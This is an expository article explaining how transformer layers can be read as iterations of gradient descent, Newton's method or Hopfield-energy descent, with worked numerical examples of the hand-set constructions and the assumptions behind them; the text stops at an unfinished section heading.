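# Transformer layers read as iterations of an optimization algorithm

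## What it means to read a layer as one step of an algorithm

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as a passage of text, through a stack of layers. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the design in 2017, and it remains the core of today's large language models. Each layer computes a correction and adds it to what the earlier layers produced. Many numerical algorithms have a similar structure, starting from a rough guess and correcting it repeatedly until it is good enough. This resemblance has led researchers to ask whether a transformer's layers are the iterations of such an algorithm. The usual candidate is gradient descent, which engineers also use to train the network.

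The idea is slightly older than the transformer. In *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) studied earlier networks whose layers also add to a running state. They argued that a group of successive layers refines its estimates of the same features, rather than each layer computing a new and more abstract representation, as was commonly thought. Interest grew after 2020, when large language models turned out to learn new tasks from a few examples in their input. The view that transformers do this by running a learning algorithm on those examples is influential, according to *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026).

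### The parts of a transformer

The network turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a vector, a list of numbers that may be hundreds long in a small model and tens of thousands long in a large one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream as it travels up through the layers. At any depth, the residual stream equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far, so whatever one layer adds stays unless a later layer subtracts it. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at each position into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and the scores give the probabilities of the next token.

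A layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention moves information between tokens. Three learned matrices turn the vector hᵢ of token i into a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. To update token i, attention takes the dot product of qᵢ with the key of every token j and divides it by √d, where d is the length of the key. It then applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the results and divides them by their sum, so that the weights are positive and add up to one:

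aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

hᵢ ← hᵢ + O Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

O is a fourth learned matrix that maps the averaged values back into the residual stream. Several of these operations, called heads, run in parallel, each with its own matrices, and their outputs are summed. In a language model, a mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) compares attention to a kernel smoother, a statistical method that predicts the value at a new point by averaging the values at nearby points. In attention, the measure of nearness is learned during training.

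The feed-forward part, usually called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original length. Real models also rescale the vectors between these operations, which much of the theory leaves out. Many theorists simplify attention further by dropping the softmax, which leaves linear attention. Its output is a plain weighted sum of the values, and with the right parameters, one such layer performs exactly one step of gradient descent on a regression problem.

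### Least squares and gradient descent

Regression means fitting a formula to examples. Take two examples, x = 1 with y = 2 and x = 2 with y = 3, and the model y = wx. No single w fits both. The least-squares solution is the w with the smallest squared error, that is, the minimum of

L(w) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (w xᵢ − yᵢ)²

where N is the number of examples. The slope of this loss is 2.5w − 4, which is zero at w = 1.6. Gradient descent reaches the same place without solving the equation. It starts anywhere and repeatedly moves w a little way against the slope:

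wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η L′(wₖ)

The learning rate is η. If w starts at 0 and η = 0.1, the first three steps take w to 0.4, 0.7 and 0.925, each removing a quarter of the remaining distance to 1.6. With η = 0.4, the first step reaches 1.6. With η above 0.8, each step overshoots 1.6 and ends farther from it than it began, so w diverges. The factor 2.5 in the slope is the curvature of the loss, and it determines which learning rates work.

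Adding an intercept makes the model y = wx + b. The loss is then a bowl over two parameters, steep in one direction and nearly flat in another. For these two examples the curvatures are about 3.43 and 0.073, which gives a condition number (their ratio) of about 47. The learning rate has to stay below 0.58 or gradient descent diverges along the steep direction, and at rates that low it makes little progress along the flat one. Even the best fixed learning rate shrinks the error by only about 4% per step, so cutting it a hundredfold takes more than a hundred steps.

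A preconditioner is a matrix P that rescales the gradient before the step, so that the parameters move by −ηP∇L instead of −η∇L. If P is the inverse of the curvature matrix and η = 1, the update is Newton's method and solves the problem in one step. Cruder choices of P give part of the speedup with less computation. A good P depends on the data. Zhao points out that a transformer trained on one kind of example may learn a preconditioner that suits those examples but slows progress, or does harm, on others.

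### The layer update beside the descent update

Write hₗ for the residual stream at layer l, and fₗ for everything that layer computes. Write E for some function that assigns a single number to a state. The two updates are then

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + fₗ(hₗ)  (a transformer layer)

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ − η∇E(hₖ)  (a step of gradient descent)

A transformer layer with a residual connection and a step of an optimization algorithm both add an increment to a state and keep the state in the same space, so one can compare successive states and even leave a step out. Let fₗ be the increment that layer l adds, E a function of the state, and η a step size. If fₗ equals −η∇E in every layer, the transformer is running gradient descent on E.

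Gradient descent applies the same rule at every step, but each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights, which is why f has a subscript. *Context Collapse* (2026) therefore concludes that anyone who reads each layer as a gradient step should study the weight-tied transformer, in which all layers share the same weights. Separate weights do not refute the reading, because a solver can change its learning rate or preconditioner from step to step. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues had to tune two constants for each of the five steps to match a five-layer model with separate weights. Each tuned constant makes a match easier to obtain, and so less informative.

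The deeper mismatch is that a transformer's definition doesn't include an energy function E. Any single update v lowers some function, for instance E(h) = −v·h, so the claim that a layer lowers an energy has content only if one E accounts for the updates on many inputs, and preferably across many layers. A smooth update rule is the gradient of some function only when its matrix of partial derivatives is symmetric, which is generally not the case for layers with independently learned matrices. *Transformers from an Optimization Perspective* (Yang, Huang and Wipf, 2022) lists asymmetric weights among four obstacles to finding an energy function for the transformer. The other three are the interactions between tokens, the nonlinear functions, and the need for two different operations, attention and the feed-forward part, to lower the same E.

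One candidate for E is always available: the loss on which the network was trained. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, worked this out for residual networks, image classifiers whose blocks also add to a running state. If the increments are small, the final loss is approximately

L(h_final) ≈ L(hᵢ) + Σⱼ fⱼ(hⱼ) · ∂L/∂hⱼ

where the sum runs over the blocks from i onwards. Training lowers the left side, so it pushes each product on the right to be negative, which means that each block tends to move the state downhill on the loss. Their measurements on small photographs agreed, most clearly in the upper blocks. The first few blocks, in some of the networks, changed the state drastically. When the experimenters naively forced blocks to share weights, the representations blew up and the network overfitted, which is awkward for the idea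 that all the blocks perform the same step.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) repeated the measurement on Pythia 6.9B, an open language model with 32 layers. It reports the cosine between each layer's update and the gradient of the loss. This cosine is −1 when the update points straight downhill and 0 when the two are perpendicular. In every layer it was negative at least 95% of the time, and its size never exceeded 0.05. Random vectors in so large a space would typically give smaller values, so the alignment is not just chance. But even a cosine of −0.05 puts the update about 87 degrees away from the downhill direction. The loss also depends on the true next token, which the network does not have when it makes its prediction, so no layer can be computing this gradient. Any network whose layers improve the prediction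 a little on average would also show mostly negative cosines.

The same researchers deleted layers one at a time and found that the loss barely rose unless the missing layer was the first. More recent studies of depth also find gradual refinement. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that current models use the second half of their layers to adjust the probabilities for the current token, and that deeper models spread the same kind of computation over more, smaller steps. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found that the top predictions in early layers are mostly very common tokens, statistical guesses that later layers refine to fit the context. These results make it reasonable to speak of iteration, but they don't determine E or the update rule, since many procedures refine a guess.

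### A model of the examples, or the tokens themselves

In work that does specify E, the state that the algorithm adjusts is either a model of the examples in the prompt or the token vectors.

The proposal about examples comes from work on in-context learning, in which a model improves at a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same. A user might give a language model several English words with their French translations and then one more English word, and the model supplies the translation. Natural language makes it hard to tell what the model learned from the prompt and what it already knew, so most studies use artificial tasks. *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) writes the standard prompt as

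x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), …, xₙ, f(xₙ), xₙ₊₁

where f is an unknown function and the model has to predict f(xₙ₊₁). The final input is the query (the word has nothing to do with the query vectors of attention). In the simplest case f is linear, so that y = w·x for some hidden vector w. von Oswald and colleagues mostly used ten examples with ten-dimensional inputs. They drew a new w for every training task, so that the network could not memorize any one w and had to work it out from the prompt.

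Ordinary training adjusts the transformer's weights over many tasks. A second learning process happens within each prompt, where those weights are frozen and the network has to find something that plays the role of w. On the gradient-descent reading, E is the in-context loss, the squared error of a linear model on the prompt's examples, and each layer improves that model by one step. No layer needs to store w explicitly, because the tokens carry the targets yᵢ. Von Oswald and colleagues observe that changing the linear model's weights has the same effect on the loss as suitably changing those targets.

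In the proposal about token vectors, the layers optimize the residual stream itself. Yang and colleagues describe a different pair of nested problems. The transformer's weights define an energy E over all the token vectors, and the layers move those vectors towards low energy. Training adjusts the weights until the low-energy states are useful. *YuriiFormer* (2026) splits E into an interaction energy between tokens, which attention lowers, and a potential energy of each token alone, which the feed-forward part lowers. This reading doesn't require examples or labels, so it applies to any text.

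The energy reading is more general, but a low energy has no meaning outside the network. An in-context loss measures the error on the examples in the prompt, so anyone can compute it from the prompt. It also leads to a more precise prediction, that the model's output after three layers should match the output of three steps of gradient descent, whereas an energy over token vectors leads only to the prediction that E goes down.

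### Could run it, does run it, built to run it

Writers on this subject make three claims that sound alike and need quite different support.

Reading a layer as one step of an algorithm can mean that a transformer could run the algorithm, given suitable weights. One can prove this by writing down the weights and checking the algebra. Zhao discusses the extreme form of this claim, theorems showing that large enough transformers can approximate almost any continuous rule that turns a prompt into a prediction. Gradient descent is then one possibility among very many. Zhao stresses that such a theorem does not show that training will find those weights.

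A stronger claim is that a trained transformer does run the algorithm. von Oswald and colleagues use a construction to show that a transformer can run it, and experiments to argue that trained ones do. Good predictions are weak evidence for the stronger claim. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Liang and colleagues (2022) trained standard transformers from scratch on linear functions, and the predictions on new functions were about as accurate as those of least squares. But least squares is close to the best that any method can do on such data, so any good predictor would give similar answers. Gradient descent run for long enough, Newton's method and a direct solution all reach the least-squares answer. Telling these algorithms apart requires looking at intermediate layers, at the weights, or at prompts unlike the training data. von Oswald and colleagues compared the weights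 for a single linear attention layer. After correcting for scale, they averaged the trained weights with the hand-set ones, and the loss was identical. They expected results on such simplified models to explain only part of in-context learning.

Some theorems fall between these two claims. As *Context Collapse* recounts, Ahn and colleagues (2023) proved that a simplified linear transformer performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent when its weights are optimal for linear regression. This is stronger than proving that suitable weights exist, because it identifies what the best weights do. It does not show that training reaches those weights, which takes a separate proof about how the weights change during training.

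The remaining claim concerns networks designed to run an algorithm. In *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization*, Xu, Couturier and colleagues (2026) define an energy for each token, given the tokens before it, and derive attention and feed-forward layers as gradient steps on it. These layers take descent steps by construction, so the open question is whether the network works well. Theirs matched ordinary transformers at around a hundred million parameters, which is small by current standards. That result is little evidence about what ordinary transformers do, but the derivation shows that an ordinary attention layer coincides with a descent step on this energy when its key matrix equals its value matrix and its query matrix equals its output matrix. Ordinary transformers learn all four matrices separately, and nothing in their training requires either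 pair to match.

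## Weights set by hand so that layers carry out gradient descent or Newton's method

Von Oswald and colleagues make a transformer run gradient descent with one linear attention head per step. Their proof starts from an identity about squared error that does not involve transformers.

### A gradient step as a change to the data

Take a linear model y = Wx, where W is a matrix, or a single row of numbers if y is one number. On the same squared-error loss as before, one step of gradient descent changes W by

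ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ

so each example contributes its error multiplied by its input. After the step, the error on example j is

(W + ΔW)xⱼ − yⱼ = Wxⱼ − (yⱼ − ΔWxⱼ)

Changing the model's weights by ΔW and keeping the target yⱼ gives the same error as keeping the old weights and moving the target to yⱼ − ΔWxⱼ. A transformer reading a prompt can edit the data but not the model, so it can take the gradient step by moving the targets.

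Substituting the formula for ΔW gives the edit that target j needs:

−ΔWxⱼ = (η/N) Σᵢ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢ·xⱼ)

This is a sum over the examples in which example i has weight xᵢ·xⱼ, and linear attention computes sums of that form. Proposition 1 in the paper matches the two term by term. Each token eⱼ = (xⱼ, yⱼ) holds the input and target of one example. The query and key matrices keep x and set y to zero, so the dot product of query j and key i is xᵢ·xⱼ. The value matrix turns token i into (0, W₀xᵢ − yᵢ), where W₀ is the initial model. The output matrix multiplies the result by η/N. The head then adds (0, −ΔWxⱼ) to token j, so the token becomes (xⱼ, yⱼ − ΔWxⱼ).

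The same head also updates the query token, whose last entry starts at −W₀x, the negative of the initial model's prediction. The head adds −ΔWx to get −(W₀ + ΔW)x, and a final sign change gives the updated model's prediction.

A second layer with the same weights takes the second step. Its value for example i is W₀xᵢ − (yᵢ − ΔWxᵢ), which equals (W₀ + ΔW)xᵢ − yᵢ, the error of the model after the first step. K layers therefore take K steps. Other weights compute the same steps, since multiplying the values by a nonzero number and dividing the keys by it leaves the layer's output unchanged. Anyone who compares trained weights with these has to correct for this rescaling first.

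### The construction with numbers

Suppose the prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query x = 3. Both examples lie on y = 2x, so the right answer is 6. Let η = 0.2 and W₀ = 0. The output matrix then multiplies by η/N = 0.1.

In the first layer, the values are the errors of the zero model, −2 and −4, and the keys are 1 and 2. The sum of value times key is −2 − 8 = −10, and multiplying by 0.1 gives −1. Each token therefore adds −1 times its own x to its last entry. The targets fall from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2, and the query token's last entry goes from 0 to −3, so the network predicts 3. In the next layer, the errors and the resulting change are half as large.

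| Layers | Target of (1, 2) | Target of (2, 4) | Last entry of the query token | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −5.25 | 5.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.25 | −5.625 | 5.625 |

The inputs are the same as in the earlier regression example, so the curvature is again 2.5, and a learning rate of 0.2 removes half of the remaining error at each step. Because W₀ is zero, the target entries hold the targets minus the current model's predictions.

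### Curved functions and separate tokens

Few interesting tasks are linear in the raw inputs, and an input and its answer are rarely in the same token of a prompt. Von Oswald and colleagues added a construction for each of these problems.

In Proposition 2, a feed-forward layer before the attention layer replaces x with a function m(x) and leaves y unchanged. The attention layer then takes a gradient descent step on the loss of the model y = W m(x), which is linear in W but can be nonlinear in x. For the examples (1, 1) and (2, 4) from the curve y = x² and the query x = 3, descent without the feed-forward layer can at best find the line through the origin with slope 1.8, which predicts 5.4. If the feed-forward layer computes m(x) = x², a single step with η = 0.1 predicts 7.65, and further steps approach the correct value of 9.

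Starting from W = 0, the prediction after one step is

ŷ = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x), with k(xᵢ, x) = m(xᵢ)·m(x)

The function k is a kernel, a measure of how similar two inputs are. The first step is therefore a form of kernel smoothing, the averaging over nearby points that Zhao compared attention to. Repeated steps solve a least-squares problem with that kernel. The proof assumes that the feed-forward layer changes x but not y, although both are in the same vector, and is simplest if only the first block has a feed-forward layer. If every block had one, the kernel would change between steps, and the paper leaves that case open.

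Proposition 3 covers prompts in which x and y alternate as separate tokens. Each token carries a code for its position, and the query matrix shifts this code by one place, so that the token holding x attends to the next token, which holds y. The head copies y into the space where the position code was. This produces the joint token (x, y) that Proposition 1 requires, but adds one layer. A second head must set the leftover y tokens to zero.

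The causal mask in a language model prevents a token from copying the token after it. The y token can instead copy the preceding x, which is the first step of another construction from the same period.

### Gradient descent from standard parts

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) worked with a more ordinary transformer, with softmax attention, a causal mask, and x and y in separate tokens. They showed that a single layer can carry out any one of four operations: copying entries from one token to a later one, applying a linear map to entries within a token, multiplying two matrices stored in a token, and dividing by a stored number. They then wrote gradient descent as a short program in these operations.

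The program takes a step on one example at a time, with a penalty λ that keeps the weights small:

w′ = w − 2α[(w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ + λw]

where α is the learning rate. The network copies xᵢ into the token of yᵢ, computes w·xᵢ, subtracts yᵢ and multiplies the difference by xᵢ. After adding the penalty term, it subtracts the scaled result from w. It copies the new vector w′ to the token of the next input and takes the dot product there, which is the prediction. The proof uses nine operations, so one step needs a fixed number of layers whatever the dimension d of the inputs. Each token stores only a few vectors of length d, and the hidden size grows in proportion to d.

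Most of the work in the proof consists of getting around the parts of a real transformer that do not fit the algebra. Softmax produces an average, but the program needs to read one particular token. Akyürek and colleagues multiply the position codes by a very large number, and the softmax then puts almost all its weight on that token. Multiplication has to come out of the feed-forward layer's nonlinear function, the GeLU, which near zero is close to a straight line plus a parabola. For small a and b,

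GeLU(a + b) − GeLU(a) − GeLU(b) ≈ √(2/π) · ab

so the network shrinks two numbers, applies this formula and enlarges the result.

The same operations also yield an algorithm based on the exact solution of ridge regression, which is least squares with the penalty λ. That solution requires the inverse of a matrix, and the Sherman–Morrison formula updates the inverse when one more example arrives. Akyürek and colleagues showed that a fixed number of layers can perform one update. In this construction, the tokens store whole matrices, so the hidden size grows with d².

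### Iterative Newton's method

Gradient descent is slow when the condition number is high. A faster route to the least-squares solution is to approximate the inverse itself. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the inputs, y the vector of targets, and S = XᵀX. If S has an inverse, the least-squares solution is w = S⁻¹Xᵀy. Iterative Newton's method starts from a rough estimate M₀ of the inverse and refines it using nothing but multiplication and subtraction:

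Mₖ₊₁ = 2Mₖ − MₖSMₖ

wₖ = MₖXᵀy

The matrix I − SMₖ is the relative error of Mₖ as an estimate of S⁻¹, and it is zero when the estimate is exact. Substituting the update for Mₖ₊₁ gives I − SMₖ₊₁ = (I − SMₖ)², so every iteration squares the error. An error of 0.1 becomes 0.01 and then 0.0001.

In the example with the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), S = 1 + 4 = 5, Xᵀy = 2 + 8 = 10, and the exact inverse is 0.2. Starting from M₀ = 0.1, the Newton estimates of the inverse are 0.1, 0.15, 0.1875 and about 0.1992. The corresponding predictions at x = 3 are 3, 4.5, 5.625 and 5.977, which gradient descent reaches after 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps. Each gradient descent step halves the relative error, while each Newton step squares it, so every Newton step doubles the number of gradient descent steps needed to match it.

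The match is exact because M₀ equals η/N, which makes M₀Xᵀy the result of one gradient step from zero. With several input dimensions, the doubling still holds if M₀ is η/N times the identity matrix. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead starts from M₀ = αS, where α is a small positive number. The squaring still occurs, but the iterates no longer coincide with particular gradient steps.

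The method converges only if α, which sets the starting value, is strictly below 2/‖SSᵀ‖, as Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024) state in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* Fu and colleagues define the method with α equal to 2/‖SSᵀ‖. In the example, this makes M₀ = 0.4 and M₁ = 0, and the estimate then stays at zero. The slip does not affect their theorem, which requires only that some suitable α exists.

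Gradient descent needs on the order of κ log(1/ε) steps to reach an error of ε on a problem with condition number κ, while Newton's method needs on the order of log κ + log log(1/ε). Raising κ from 100 to 10,000 multiplies gradient descent's steps by a hundred but adds only about a dozen to Newton's.

### One layer for each Newton iteration

The construction of Fu and colleagues avoids storing the d² entries of the matrix Mₖ by storing only its products with the token vectors. At every stage, token t holds Mₖxₜ and xₜ. In the next layer, the query is a multiple of xₜ, and the key and value of token j are both Mₖxⱼ. Attention sums over the examples to get a multiple of MₖSMₖxₜ, which the layer scales to −½MₖSMₖxₜ and adds to Mₖxₜ. The feed-forward part doubles the result, giving (2Mₖ − MₖSMₖ)xₜ = Mₖ₊₁xₜ. In the example, the token for x = 1 holds 0.1. Attention lowers this to 0.075, and the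 feed-forward part doubles it to 0.15, which is M₁.

The construction in Theorem 5.1 of their paper uses k + 8 layers, with a hidden size proportional to d. Three layers set up M₀, k layers perform k iterations, and five layers add up the products yⱼMₖxⱼ to form the weight vector and multiply it by the query input.

The attention in this proof applies ReLU(z) = max(z, 0) to each dot product, instead of using softmax, and divides by the number of examples. Two heads can recover the plain dot product because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. As printed, the proof gives both heads the same value matrix, so their outputs would add to |z| instead. Reversing the sign of one value matrix fixes this.

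An earlier construction, in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023), was much deeper. It is a 13-layer transformer whose output becomes its next input. The input sequence contains a program, a memory and a scratchpad, and each pass through the layers executes one instruction. Nine layers fetch the instruction, move data and handle jumps, and up to four more carry out the operation, with matrix transposition needing the most. Later papers, including that of Fu and colleagues, count 13 layers per Newton iteration. But the program printed in the paper uses six instructions per iteration: two multiplications, a subtraction, a transposition, an increment of the counter and a jump back. Each iteration therefore takes 78 layer applications, although the number of distinct layers stays at 13 however long the program runs.

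That construction was not meant to be efficient, and the 2024 paper, which shares several of its authors, reduced it to two linear attention layers with two heads each. The smaller network receives the matrix to invert directly as input. The same paper also covers logistic regression, where each target is one of two classes and no formula gives the solution. To reach error ε in that case, the depth grows only with log log(1/ε), but the width grows with 1/ε⁸, so halving the error multiplies the width by 256.

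### What the proofs assume

None of these constructions describes a standard language model exactly, and they depart from it in different places.

| Construction | Computes | Layers | Attention | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| von Oswald and colleagues | one gradient step on all examples | 1 | linear, unmasked | x and y in one token |
| Akyürek and colleagues | one gradient step on one example | constant | softmax, causal | x and y in separate tokens |
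| Fu and colleagues | k Newton iterations | k + 8 | ReLU, unmasked | x and y in separate tokens |
| Giannou and colleagues, 2023 | one program instruction per pass | 13, looped | softmax, unmasked | matrix and program |
| Giannou and colleagues, 2024 | one Newton iteration | 2 | linear, unmasked | matrix |

A language model's mask changes the result in Proposition 1. If the network in the worked example had this mask, the first layer would still predict 3, because the query token comes last and can attend to both examples. But the token for (1, 2) could attend only to itself, so its target would fall to 1.8 instead of 1. The second layer would then predict 4.74 instead of 4.5, which is closer to 6 but is no longer the second step of gradient descent on the loss over both examples.

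The proposition also excludes the query token from the keys and values. This makes no difference in the first layer of the example, because the token's last entry is zero. By the second layer that entry is −3, so if the token supplied a key and a value, it would count as a training example with input 3 and target −3, and the prediction would drop to 1.8. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that the exclusion is unnecessary for a single step from W₀ = 0, but as this example shows, a stack of such layers still needs it.

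Softmax is a smaller obstacle because eᶻ is close to 1 + z for small scores, so a softmax head behaves roughly like a linear head with a constant added to every weight. Von Oswald and colleagues remove the constant by subtracting a second head. The approximation fails for large scores, and the softmax denominator still varies with the prompt. Fu and colleagues do not need the approximation, but their theorem applies to unmasked ReLU attention, and their experiments used a model with softmax and a causal mask.

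### What a construction proves about trained models

Setting weights by hand proves only that a trained model could implement an algorithm. Akyürek and colleagues describe their results as bounds on what suffices to implement an algorithm, "though not necessarily learn" it. Von Oswald and colleagues criticize them on this point, saying it has not been shown that training would produce the nine-operation program.

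Weights can be set by hand to carry out many algorithms, including gradient descent, exact ridge regression, Newton's method and faster relatives of Newton's method that cube the error at each step or raise it to a higher power. Showing that a transformer can carry out one of these algorithms therefore doesn't favour it over the others. Giannou and colleagues built a nine-layer looped transformer that runs a one-instruction computer, which can be programmed to run any algorithm. They suggest that models such as GPT-3 might use similar subroutines, but they urge caution because their designs have nothing in common with the way real models are trained.

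A construction is useful as a precise hypothesis about what trained networks compute. Proposition 1 sets the product of the key and query matrices, up to scale, to the identity on x and zero elsewhere, and researchers can look for that pattern in a small trained network. The Newton construction implies that token t holds Mₖxₜ after k iterations. This could be checked with a probe, a small model trained to read quantities out of a network's activations.

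Hypotheses this specific can also be shown to be wrong. The program of Akyürek and colleagues needs a new group of layers for every example, so a single pass over the 40 examples in their experiments would take far more than the 16 layers of their best-performing network. The construction of Fu and colleagues completes one Newton iteration per layer, but the middle layers of the model they trained advanced by about three iterations each, so that model cannot have exactly the weights given in their proof.

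## Standard layers derived as descent steps on an energy function

The constructions in the previous section start from an algorithm and supply weights that make a layer carry it out. Several researchers have instead chosen an energy function, differentiated it and compared the result with a standard layer. This shows which of the layer's matrices would have to match for the layer to be a descent step.

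### Attention as recall from a Hopfield network

A Hopfield network, which John Hopfield introduced in 1982, is a model of memory. It stores a set of patterns and recovers one of them from a noisy version by moving its state downhill on an energy with minima at the stored patterns. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, designed a version with continuous states. For patterns p₁, …, p_N and a state s, its energy is, up to a constant,

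E(s) = −(1/β) log Σⱼ exp(β pⱼ·s) + ½ s·s

The logarithm term is low when s has a large dot product with at least one pattern. The quadratic term keeps s from growing without limit. The number β, an inverse temperature, sets how sharply the network separates the patterns. The update is

s ← Σⱼ aⱼ pⱼ, with aⱼ = exp(β pⱼ·s) / Σₘ exp(β pₘ·s)

The logarithm term, with its minus sign, is concave, so its tangent at the current state lies on or above it everywhere. Replacing the term with this tangent gives an upper bound on the energy. Up to a constant, the bound is −(Σⱼ aⱼpⱼ)·s + ½ s·s, a quadratic with its minimum at Σⱼ aⱼpⱼ. The bound equals the energy at the current state, so moving to the bound's minimum cannot raise the energy. This update is also a gradient step of size one, because the gradient of E is s − Σⱼ aⱼpⱼ.

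This is softmax attention, with the patterns as keys, the state as a query and β = 1/√d. Take the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1), the state (1, 0) and β = 1. The dot products are 1 and 0, the softmax weights are 0.731 and 0.269, and the new state is (0.731, 0.269). The energy falls from −0.813 to −0.916. Further updates move the state towards (0.5, 0.5), the average of the two patterns, where the energy is −0.943, so the network cannot retrieve them separately at this β. When β exceeds 2, each pattern has its own minimum. At β = 8, one update from (1, 0) gives about (0.9997, 0.0003), which is almost exactly the minimum. The minimum is still slightly different from the pattern, and *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) lists this approximate retrieval as one of the drawbacks of the design.

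Ramsauer and colleagues proved that one update is typically enough to retrieve a pattern when the patterns are well separated. On their account, one attention layer performs a nearly complete retrieval, so successive layers are not iterations of one longer search. They also used the theory to describe the heads of trained transformers, which mostly average over all patterns in the first layers and over subsets of them in higher layers.

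The Hopfield update only partly matches a transformer layer. It replaces the state, whereas a transformer layer adds to it. The value matrix is applied only after retrieval and does not appear in the energy. Yang and colleagues add that the Hopfield state changes while the patterns stay fixed, but in a transformer every token is both a state and a pattern.

### Recovering the residual connection

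Leaving out the quadratic term solves the first problem. The gradient is then −Σⱼ aⱼpⱼ, and a step of size one gives s + Σⱼ aⱼpⱼ, which is attention with a residual connection. In the example, the state goes from (1, 0) to (1.731, 0.269), and the energy without the quadratic term falls from −1.313 to −1.939.

A gradient step of any size lowers a concave function, so this version cannot overshoot. But it has no minimum, because the energy keeps falling as the state grows in the direction of any pattern. In the example, the entries of the state add up to 1 at the start, 2 after one step and 3 after two, and the sum keeps growing. The quadratic term would stop this growth, but the update would lose its plain residual connection. Half a step on the full Hopfield energy gives (0.866, 0.134), and the old state enters that result at only half its value.

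Ren, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers as Intrinsic Optimizers*, reach the same energy from statistical physics. Each token j in the context exerts an energy Eⱼ on the token that moves. The weights aⱼ minimize the free energy

F = Σⱼ aⱼEⱼ + T Σⱼ aⱼ log aⱼ

where T is the temperature. The first sum favours tokens with low energy, and the second favours spreading the weight evenly. The softmax weights are the exact minimizer, and the minimum value is −T log Σⱼ exp(−Eⱼ/T). With Eⱼ = −pⱼ·s and T = 1, the two sums in the example are −0.731 and −0.582, which add up to the −1.313 above. An attention layer therefore solves for the weights exactly and then takes a single gradient step in s.

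Ren and colleagues start from a spring-like energy, Eⱼ = ½|s − Whⱼ|², where s is the vector being updated, hⱼ is the vector of token j and W is a learned matrix. This energy has a minimum, but its gradient contains s, so a descent step would shrink the residual connection again. They therefore assume that s and all the Whⱼ have the same length, so that the spring energy differs from −s·Whⱼ only by a constant. A step generally changes the length of s, which breaks the assumption unless something restores that length. If the vectors are only bounded in length, the layer descends an upper bound on the free energy.

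Their framework also covers linear attention, with the energy −(T/2) Σⱼ (s·Whⱼ)². In the example, with W the identity and T = 1, one step moves the state from (1, 0) to (2, 0) and lowers the energy from −0.5 to −2. Each further step doubles the state again, so this energy has no minimum either.

According to Xu and colleagues, Ravuri and Lawrence (2025) interpret a transformer block as gradient descent on a variational bound, a tractable substitute for the probability of the data under a model. Here, the model is a probabilistic form of Laplacian eigenmaps, a method that places related data points close together.

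### Which matrices have to match

These derivations use one matrix W or none, while an attention head has four. Xu and colleagues work out the consequences for all four. They give token i a variable x that starts at hᵢ, and hold the vectors h₁, …, hᵢ fixed. With k running over the heads, the energy is

E(x) = −τ Σₖ log Σⱼ exp((Qₖx)·(Kₖhⱼ)/τ)

where Qₖ and Kₖ are the query and key matrices, τ is the temperature, and j runs from 1 to i. By the chain rule, the derivative of (Qₖx)·(Kₖhⱼ) with respect to x is QₖᵀKₖhⱼ. One step of size one from x = hᵢ therefore gives

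hᵢ ← hᵢ + Σₖ Qₖᵀ Σⱼ aₖⱼ Kₖhⱼ

In the standard layer, the value matrix V replaces the second K and the output matrix O replaces Qᵀ. The two layers agree if OV = QᵀK, for example when V = K and O = Qᵀ, because the standard layer depends on V and O only through their product. Under this constraint, a head copies from a token the same property that attracted its attention, whereas an ordinary head can attend to a token because of one property and copy another.

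A different energy gives the gated feed-forward layer common in current language models. That layer computes D((Gh) ∘ σ(Uh)), where U and G project the vector up to a longer one, D projects it back down, σ is a nonlinear function, and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. The energy is

E(x) = −(Gh)·φ(Ux)

where φ is a function whose derivative is σ. A step from x = h adds Uᵀ((Gh) ∘ σ(Uh)), so the layer matches if D = Uᵀ.

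The derivation works only because the gate, Gh, stays fixed as x changes. If h = 2, U = G = 1, and σ(z) = max(z, 0), the layer gives 2 + 2·2 = 6. If the gate changed with x, the energy would be −x³/2 for positive x, and one step would give 8 instead. The two weight ties remove about half of the attention parameters and a third of the feed-forward parameters, and the small models that Xu and colleagues trained with them performed modestly worse.

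### Why most updates are not gradients

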